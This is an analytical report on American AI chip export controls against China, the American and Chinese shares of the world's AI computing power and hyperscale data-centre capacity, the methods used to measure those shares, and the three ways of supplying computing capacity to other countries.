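# The American lead in AI chip exports and hyperscale cloud capacity, and how long export controls can preserve it

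## The American lead and the export controls that protect it

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models in data centres. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones and sell them worldwide, and a few American cloud companies own a large share of the data centres that run them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines Chinese factories would need to make comparable ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

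Defenders of the rules tend to argue in one breath that America leads in computing power and that the controls keep it there. That argument holds four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. American firms lead the world in selling advanced AI chips abroad.
2. American firms hold most hyperscale capacity, meaning the very large cloud data centres of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle.
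3. Controls on chipmaking tools hold down how many AI chips Chinese factories can make, and how good those chips are.
4. The American lead lasts as long as those controls work.

"Selling abroad" here means sales by American firms to foreign buyers. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and many never pass through an American port, so customs figures for American exports will understate these sales.

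The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump’s Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025) puts the American share of hyperscale capacity above 50% and the American share of AI supercomputing worldwide at almost three quarters. The first figure covers more than AI, since hyperscale data centres also run e-mail, shops and databases. The same commentary calls the lead tenuous, because most of the computing capacity of the 2030s does not exist yet. Chris McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, is more confident about the American lead in hardware, but thinks China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If that is right, the United States would have few other advantages in AI if it lost its hardware lead.

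Some of the four claims could be true while others are false. American firms could go on selling the most chips while foreign owners took over more of the data centres. Chinese factories could stay far behind while Chinese AI companies found computing power elsewhere. McGuire estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold to China in 2026, would supply more computing power than Chinese factories could until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The claim about duration is the hardest to test because it is both a forecast and a claim about cause. Some of the lead does not depend on the controls, since Nvidia would still have better software and a long head start in chip design if they ended tomorrow.

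### How an AI chip comes to exist

Engineers at Nvidia, AMD and Google design chips with specialised software, much of it from two other American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. None of the three chip designers has a factory that could make the chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always run by TSMC in Taiwan.

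TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, other machines etch material away or deposit new layers, and inspection machines check for faults. This cycle repeats many times. TSMC then cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. A logic die, which does the arithmetic, can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

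A logic die sits idle when data reaches it too slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM by stacking memory dies. A packaging plant sets the stacks beside the logic dies on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper wires. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in this way. The industry calls the finished package a chip, but people also use the word for a single die, and a reader who confuses the two can double a production figure.

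*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists companies that supply chipmaking equipment, including ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and four American companies. Applied Materials and Lam Research make process tools, KLA makes inspection tools, and Cymer makes light sources for lithography machines. A Dutch lithography machine can therefore contain American parts, which give the US government some legal control over where the machine goes.

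At the end of the chain, server makers mount the packages in racks (one Nvidia design links 72 packages), and hyperscalers install thousands of these racks. The hyperscalers train their own models on some of this capacity and rent out the rest.

The United States is strongest at the two ends of this chain, chip design and cloud services, and is also strong in several kinds of chipmaking tool. In between, it depends on Taiwan for foundry work, South Korea for most of the memory, and the Netherlands for the most advanced lithography. It could not deny China the best tools by itself, so the Biden administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on toolmakers with American ones (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

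### Nodes, yield and units of computing power

A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Nodes are named by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes, but the number is now a label rather than a measurement. Nodes are better compared by how many transistors fit into a given area. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin generation, at roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits 113 million.

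Yield is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work. Flaws fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is likelier to catch one. In the simplest model the yield of a die is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. Suppose, purely for illustration, that D is 0.2. A die of 6.65 square centimetres then works 26% of the time, and one of 4 square centimetres 45% of the time. Those are about the sizes of the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, and in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason why Huawei went smaller.

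American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A processor can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so without the multiplication the same chip would have two ratings.

Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, shows how TPP is calculated. Nvidia lists the chip at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a hardware page on its computing portal, explains that this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and that the figure halves without it. The rules count only "dense" operations, the ones done without skipping, which leaves 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit mode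 gives about the same result, at about 990 trillion dense operations times 16. Using the sparse 8-bit figure by mistake would give a TPP of nearly 32,000.

A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by the H100's. The table gives this value for the Ascend 950 and for Nvidia's B300, a late Blackwell chip, using Epoch AI's figures.

| Chip | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | H100-equivalents |
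|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 3.4 |

Huawei's AI chip output is much smaller relative to Nvidia's when measured by computing power instead of number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, it estimates 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

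Still, this is theoretical computing power. The B300's rating applies only to work that can be done with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support. TPP also leaves out memory. The H20, which Nvidia cut down to meet American limits, has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power by McGuire's comparison. The Foundation for American Innovation still calls it "formidable" for serving AI models to users because it kept its fast memory. Software and engineering also affect performance. The Ascend 910C's specifications are close to the H100's, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs only 60% as well.

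### Controls on chips, on tools and on remote access

A Chinese company can get computing power from chips made in China, American chips brought into China, or American chips rented remotely in data centres abroad. American controls now affect all three sources, with different rules for each.

BIS usually controls a product by requiring a licence rather than banning it outright. It announces whether it will review applications with a presumption of denial, with a presumption of approval, or case by case. It can therefore open a market without taking anything off the list of controlled goods, as it did for the H200 and some other chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the foreign direct product rule, goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment can also need an American licence. BIS applied that rule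 to Huawei's chip suppliers in 2020.

The first controls aimed at AI were on chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes how the October 2022 package stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions whose chip-to-chip link ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its test on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, and the new test covered both chips. The revised rule (BIS, 2023) also requires a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, so a subsidiary in Singapore faces the same rule as its parent in Shenzhen.

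Controls on tools and components apply earlier in production, limiting what Chinese factories can make for themselves. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that they cover chipmaking machines, their parts and, since December 2024, HBM. A Chinese factory that can make a good logic die still needs HBM to finish a leading AI chip. McGuire credits the tool controls with holding SMIC at the 7-nanometre node.

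Remote access was a late addition to the export controls. By McGuire's reading, the rules in force in December 2025 let Chinese companies rent American AI chips through the cloud but not own them. BIS (2026) says its November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule applies to data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the computing power of about 758 H100s.

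### The main rules, October 2022 to November 2026

The entries up to September 2025 mostly follow the Congressional Research Service, with some dates from Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The Entity List is BIS's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools bound for China.
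- January 2023: BIS extends these controls to Macau.
- June 2023: The Netherlands moves to restrict sales of more ASML equipment.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the chip and tool rules; the new chip rule takes effect on 17 November.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds controls on HBM and on more tools, and puts 140 organisations on the Entity List.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips.
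- 16 January 2025: BIS gives foundries and packaging firms new duties to check their customers.
- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 to China.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, and warns that using Huawei's Ascend chips may break American law.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government.
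- September 2025: BIS withdraws standing permissions for Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China, with effect from 31 December.
- 30 September 2025: BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List controls to companies that listed organisations own by half or more.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China in return for a payment to the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts.
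- 15 January 2026: BIS moves applications to sell certain AI chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that the 2023 licence rule still covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold through 10 January 2027.
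- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect; it also adds licence requirements for five more countries and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster reports.

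## Measuring who owns AI computing power and where it stands

Published figures for the American share of AI computing power differ widely. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the share at about 60% for 2025 and predicted 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026). *Data Center Deluge* (2026), a July weekly note from the asset manager Payden, put it at 93%. Neither estimate came with a definition, so it is hard to tell whether they conflict.

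### Four choices behind a national share

An assessor can count chips when their makers sell them or when data centres switch them on. Sales are easier to trace because listed companies report revenue, but they include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership data estimates that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 781,000 were running and the other 8% were waiting for power.

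Different companies may own a chip, operate the building that houses it and use its computing power. At Stargate Abilene, a very large site in Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or share the site, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. All four companies are American, so national totals are the same whichever company the chips are counted under. The totals would depend on that choice if the site were abroad or the customer were foreign. The right way to count depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know which chips it could protect or cut off in a crisis needs to know who owns them and where they are. Someone predicting how good Chinese AI models will be needs to know how much computing power Chinese developers can use, wherever the chips are.

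The American share also depends on whether the count covers only AI chips or all servers. The International Data Center Authority's *Global Data Center Report (2026)* puts all the world's data centres at 67.7 gigawatts, with 43% in the United States and 8.5 gigawatts, or 13%, in China. That total includes servers for banks, online shops and video streaming, and the American share of it is far below any careful estimate for AI chips.

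Finally, an assessor can measure the stock of existing chips or the flow of new ones. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When a stock grows 3.3-fold a year, roughly 70% of it is less than a year old. If that pace held, the world's AI computing power in March 2025 would be about an eighth of the December 2026 total. Estimates of who holds what share therefore become outdated quickly, and a change in who buys new chips soon changes shares of the stock.

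### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from supply. It first estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, using reported revenue, average prices, and estimates from analysts and the press. It then divides those chips among owners.

Most of the work goes into Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI computing power and has many customers. For the American hyperscalers, Epoch AI proceeds in four steps:

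1. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers. The answer is usually about 50%, but the wording shifts. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta, which does not run a large cloud business. Treating the two phrases as the same would put the total wrong by up to ten percentage points.
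2. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each company buys. Together their figures give Microsoft about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data centres brought in about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was about 21%.
3. Epoch AI checks these shares against what the companies say they spent on buildings and equipment. The analysts' figures gave Meta 11%. Had that stayed constant, Nvidia's chips would have taken a falling part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, just when Meta was building AI data centres fastest. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%.
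4. Large buyers get discounts, so their share of the chips is a little higher than their share of the revenue.

The last correction has a simple form. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the number of chips they receive per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With *h* at 0.5 and a discount of 5% to 10%, this comes to between 1.03 and 1.06, so Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6%. It then runs the model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges to get an interval as well as a central estimate.

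The other chips are easier to assign to owners. Epoch AI assigns all of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, to Google and all of Amazon's to Amazon. It assigns all of Huawei's to Chinese customers, assuming that Huawei sold every chip it made. It estimates Nvidia's sales to China mainly from revenue on the less powerful versions of its chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. About a quarter of the computing power from Nvidia chips is left over, and much of it probably belongs to "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips.

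The hyperscalers' combined share is more certain than the split between them, because Nvidia discloses the combined figure. For the split, Epoch AI had to extend analysts' estimates from 2024 and early 2025 through a year in which Nvidia's shipments of computing power nearly tripled. Some of the simplifying assumptions will also stop holding. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10% to 20% of those made in 2026, which would lower Google's share without changing the American share.

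### What the ownership data show

The five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, including nearly 4 million from TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the five hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

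The 71% often quoted as the American share is too low because it leaves out every other American owner. Google's one-quarter share implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents, about 550,000 at xAI and 120,000 at Tesla add between seven and eight percentage points. That brings American ownership close to 80%, not counting the smaller American neoclouds.

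The Chinese figure is also incomplete, because it covers official sales and Huawei's output but leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to between 6% and 13%. Even 13% is far below the American share, but it is more than double the headline figure.

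A rough estimate of the world's total AI computing power helps identify unreliable country rankings. One ranking, published by the data graphics site Voronoi (2025), lists the United States at 39.6 million H100-equivalents, about twice the world total that Epoch AI's data imply. It lists the United Arab Emirates at more than 23 million from about 188,000 chips, or over 120 H100-equivalents per chip, which is far more than any chip on the market provides.

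The number of H100-equivalents also depends on how chip speed is measured. Epoch AI's ownership and data-centre figures rate each chip by its 8-bit speed. In its data-centre records, which Globaia (2026) republishes, 18,400 B300s in Melbourne count as 46,488 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. TPP, the measure in the export rules, also takes account of faster 4-bit arithmetic, which makes a B300 worth 3.4 H100s. Comparing a Chinese total from one series with an American total from the other could therefore produce an error of a third.

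### Shares by location

Before Epoch AI published its ownership data, the usual source was *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, existing rankings and web searches. It included systems that stood on one campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they started up. About 75% of their combined performance was in the United States and 15% was in China.

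The dataset compiled by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power as of March 2025. They think its distribution is broadly representative, but companies and countries disclose unevenly. For example, Google says little about where its TPUs are, and it turned out to be the largest owner of AI computing power, so the dataset may well have understated the American share. The Chinese entries are hard for outsiders to check because the researchers withhold the names of Chinese systems and round their specifications in *GPU Clusters*, the public version of the dataset. Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. That figure probably comes from the same dataset, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

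The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, describes a later Epoch AI study, from October 2026, that tracks chips through customs records. This is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. The method avoids the problem of undisclosed sites, but it misses Huawei's chips, which do not leave from Taiwan, and can miss a chip's final destination when the shipment goes first to a server factory in a third country.

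| Source | What it counts | Period | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership data | Chips sold, by owner | Stock at end of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | Just over 5% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Known large systems, by location | Stock in March 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI's customs study, as 何 reports it | Chips acquired, by location | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% |

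Differences in definition probably account for most of the gap between the first two rows, which put China's share at 15% and then, within a year, at 5%. Pilz and colleagues count any supercomputer in China as Chinese, however its chips got there, while the ownership data include only official sales and Huawei's chips. The two sources also differ in coverage. Some of the fall is real, since Epoch AI finds a declining Chinese share within its own series, but subtracting one row from the other doesn't show how much.

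The American figures are similar partly by coincidence, since the 71% covers five companies' chips in any country, while the 72% and 75% cover all chips in the United States, whoever owns them. American ownership, at close to 80%, is higher than the share located in the United States, as expected when American companies have data centres abroad.

Comparisons within a single series are safer, such as the hyperscalers' rise from 63% to 71%. Another comes from the customs study, in which the United States took 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022 but 78% of that acquired in the first half of 2026. If new chips keep arriving in that proportion, the American share of the stock will rise towards 78%. In the same study, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so counting chips would understate the American lead.

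### Where the 93% figure came from

Payden's 93% would mean a much larger lead than any of these estimates. The note appeared in the week ending 24 July 2026, and its text gives no source for the number. The text of GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World*, an Australian repost that may have helped spread the figure, gives no source either.

The most likely origin is another Epoch AI product, a database of individual AI data centres built from satellite images, permits and company statements. It launched with 13 sites, all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). In December 2026, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database still described it as mostly American data centres. Dividing the database's American total by its world total would therefore give a very high American share.

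Payden also wrote that American capacity had more than tripled in 12 months. This matches the database, whose total rose by a factor of 3.2, from 4.15 million H100-equivalents in July 2025 to 13.15 million in July 2026. But the world's total AI computing power has been growing at about the same speed, so other datasets would match too, and the source of Payden's figures remains an inference.

If the inference is right, the 93% is the American share of the sites that Epoch AI had found. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reports that these sites made up about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power in July 2026. American sites in the database would then have held 25% of the world's total. Because the other 73% is outside the database, the American share of the total could in principle be anywhere from 25% to 98%. Chinese sites are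 especially likely to be missing. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September version of the database are in China, and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

The 93% figure is also implausible because it leaves only 7% for the rest of the world, and China alone has 5% to 10%. Almost nothing would remain for Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and Southeast Asia together. The database's coverage has improved since July, to an estimated 46% on 3 December 2026, but Epoch AI's interval for that estimate runs from 30% to 79%. The database is very useful for studying particular sites, but it is the wrong source for national shares, so the 93% should not be used as one.

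### Hyperscale capacity and AI capacity

The claim that American companies hold most of the world's hyperscale capacity rests on different data, from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm that tracks the data centres of 21 large cloud and internet companies. The firm's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) ranks states and metropolitan areas by hyperscale capacity. The top 20 hold 60% of the world's total, and 15 of them are in the United States, up from 13 two years earlier. Capacity grew by 36% worldwide in a year, and by 71% in Texas. Another 915 data centres are in the pipeline, at stages from early planning to nearly ready to open.

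Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate 57% of the capacity, including their sites abroad. Meta, Oracle, Apple and CoreWeave are also among the ten largest operators, so the American share must be well above 57%.

The ranking gives no total for the United States or China by location. An unsigned web page, *Global Data Center Distribution by Region and Operator*, counts about 1,189 hyperscale sites in early 2025, with 54% in the United States and 16% in China. The page is a weak source, but its figure for China is at least plausible. Synergy puts Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing together at 17% of hyperscale capacity, and TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* puts Northern Virginia at nearly 12%. That leaves about 5% for Beijing alone, and Shanghai and Guangdong are also in the top 20.

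TechRadar's headline misreports Synergy's 15 leading markets as 15 of the world's 20 biggest "AI data centers". It also says that one state houses 12 of them, which looks like a misreading of Virginia's 12%.

Hyperscale capacity is a poor measure of AI capacity because most of it was built for other work. It has also grown more slowly, rising 36% in a year while the stock of AI computing power more than tripled annually. Northern Virginia is the largest hyperscale market, but none of the five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI lists is there. They are in or near Memphis, Abilene, Atlanta, New Carlisle in Indiana and New Albany in Ohio. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, the merged company that now includes xAI. Synergy does not name SpaceXAI among the leading operators.

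Megawatts are a poor measure of computing power, even for buildings full of AI chips. The next table uses site estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and from the records that Globaia republishes.

| Site | Main chips | Power for computing equipment (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |
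| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| CoreWeave, Norway | Nvidia B200 | 42 | 51,000 | 1,210 |

CoreWeave's site has more computing power than Alibaba's and uses a quarter of the electricity. This comparison slightly understates Alibaba's site, because H100-equivalents don't account for the H20's fast memory. Still, comparing the two countries by power capacity would greatly overstate China's position, since the controls push Chinese companies towards chips that do less computing per megawatt.

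### Capital spending in 2026

Capital spending shows where many of the next chips will go. According to Payden (2026), the five largest hyperscalers spent $470 billion in 2025 and had pledged nearly 60% more for 2026, or almost $750 billion. Phillips-Robins gives $670 billion for America's biggest technology companies in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion that companies and governments worldwide will spend on data centres. The two totals probably date from different times and cover different sets of companies. Companies also keep changing their plans. In July, Google raised its spending forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, more than twice the roughly $90 billion it spent in 2025.

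These budgets cover more than AI chips, and Amazon's includes a good deal of warehouse space. Epoch AI estimates that a new AI data centre costs $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and power supply. At that price, $200 billion would pay for about five gigawatts if Google spent all of it on AI sites, which it does not. It is also unclear how long such growth can continue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors.

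Chinese cloud companies spend much less. Alibaba, the largest of them, announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is around $18 billion a year, or less than a tenth of Google's budget for 2026. Alibaba has since said it will spend more, so the comparison is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

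Chinese companies also get less computing power for each dollar they spend. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Huawei's Horinger site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $31,000 at CoreWeave's site in Norway. Its model assumes the same cost per watt everywhere, so it misses any savings from cheaper Chinese construction or electrical equipment, but those savings would have to be very large to close a gap of 2.5 to one. Spending totals therefore understate the American lead in new computing power, at least while Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best chips.

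### One cluster counted three ways

Suppose an American cloud company buys 20,000 B300s, installs them in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and rents all of them to a Chinese AI developer. This arrangement is plausible. Epoch AI lists AI data centres in Johor, and says that Oracle rents computing power to Chinese customers from sites reportedly outside China.

At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, a cluster of 20,000 chips equals 50,000 H100s. One such cluster hardly affects the world total, but 20 would have 1 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

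| Counting rule | Country credited | Effect of the 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | United States | Five points of the American share; China stays at about 5% |
| Where the chips stand | Malaysia | Malaysia gains five points; the American and Chinese shares gain nothing |
| Who uses the chips | China | China rises from about 5% to about 10% |

All three rows are correct. The usual mistake is to mix them, for instance by taking the American share from ownership data and adding rented chips to the Chinese share. This counts the same million H100-equivalents twice, so the world's shares add up to 105%. Counting rented chips as Chinese requires subtracting them from the American share, which in this example falls from 80% to 75%.

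The third row is the hardest to fill in with real numbers because rental contracts are often secret, while companies publish revenue and satellite images show buildings. Epoch AI records users where it can. Its table lists Colossus 1, for example, as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic. For many other sites, the user is unknown.

The law can also use a different criterion from the statistics. The remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on who uses the chips, so it would apply to each cluster in the example, even though the statistics count the cluster as American by ownership and Malaysian by location. Each cluster would supply the Chinese developer with 1.08 billion TPP, 90 times the rule's threshold.

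## Supplying other countries with chips and cloud services

A foreign buyer can get American computing power by buying the chips, renting them in a local data centre that an American company runs, or using them remotely from a data centre in the United States. American companies earn money in each case, but how much control they and their government keep depends on the buyer's choice.

### Three ways to export AI capacity

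A chip sale brings in most of its revenue at once. Servers and networks make up about two-thirds of the cost of a new AI data centre, and much of that money goes to Nvidia. The buyer then owns the chips, though American law still applies to them. Morrison Foerster point out that under the November 2026 rule, a later change of use can require a licence even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. This is hard to enforce because the seller no longer sees who uses the chips. The US government can refuse to license the next shipment, but chips already in place keep working.

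An American company that runs a data centre abroad has to raise the capital itself and recover it through years of rent. In return, it knows its customers, keeps records of what they use and can close their accounts. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that two governments can claim authority over such a site. The host country can because the building is on its territory, and the United States can because the operator is American. In a serious dispute the host would have more leverage, since it controls the police and the power supply.

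Selling cloud services from data centers in the United States gives the exporter the most control, because the chips stay in the country and the company can cut off a customer within minutes. The customer avoids the cost of building its own data centers, but its data goes abroad and its service depends on a foreign government's decisions.

### American operators in 775 foreign projects

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure the share of data-centre capacity outside the United States that American companies run. In the second and third quarters of 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, about sovereign computing projects in each of 193 countries, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied hardware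 or money.

| Projects outside the United States | American operator | Chinese operator | No operator identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, by number | 18% | 8% | 53% |
| All, by investment value | 48% | 5% | 36% |
| AI projects, by number | 27% | 6% | 48% |
| AI projects, by investment value | 56% | 0% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects accounted for nearly half of the investment. American companies operated, owned, funded or supplied hardware for 93% of the AI projects by value, and every AI project with information about its chips used American designs. Chinese operators worked in a smaller group of countries, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh.

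The 48% figure counts every project without a known operator as non-American. American companies run about 75%, by value, of the projects with a known operator. If they also ran all the others, their share of the whole sample would be 84%. The sample is not random, because the researchers searched for "sovereign" projects, and Chinese projects are probably under-reported. Investment value is also only a rough measure of computing power.

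The data also end before the large Gulf announcements of 2025, which included a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that campus alone would cost about $190 billion, more than half the value of the whole dataset. Including it could change the result considerably, depending on who operates it.

Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could reach through either territory or operators. They take 54% as the share inside the United States and add 48% of the rest:

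0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

With the 56% for AI projects, the answer is 80%. There are two problems with this calculation. The 54% comes from Synergy's data on hyperscale capacity, most of which is not for AI. The formula also assumes that American companies run about half of the data centres in China. Epoch AI's customs study allows a better version, with 72% of AI computing power in the United States, about 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. Applying the 56% only to that last part gives

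0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56) = 0.82

The two errors roughly cancel out, and 82% is close to the American share of ownership. Most of this share comes from data centres in the United States, and operators abroad add about ten percentage points.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to limit exports of advanced AI chips to every country at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that sorted countries into three tiers.

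The first tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence once they had certified how they would use them. The third tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, which remained subject to the strict existing rules. All other countries were in the second tier, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states.

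Second-tier buyers faced several limits. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the national limit as 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the limit for orders without a licence, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the limit for approved companies. Because the national limit was in TPP, it would have covered fewer chips as chips became more powerful. The last column converts all the limits into B300s.

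| Second-tier buyer | Limit in H100s | Equivalent in B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyer without a licence | 1,700 | 500 |
| Whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 14,600 |
| Whole country, after an agreement with Washington | 100,000 | 29,300 |
| Company with "National Validated End User" status | 320,000 over two years | 93,800 |

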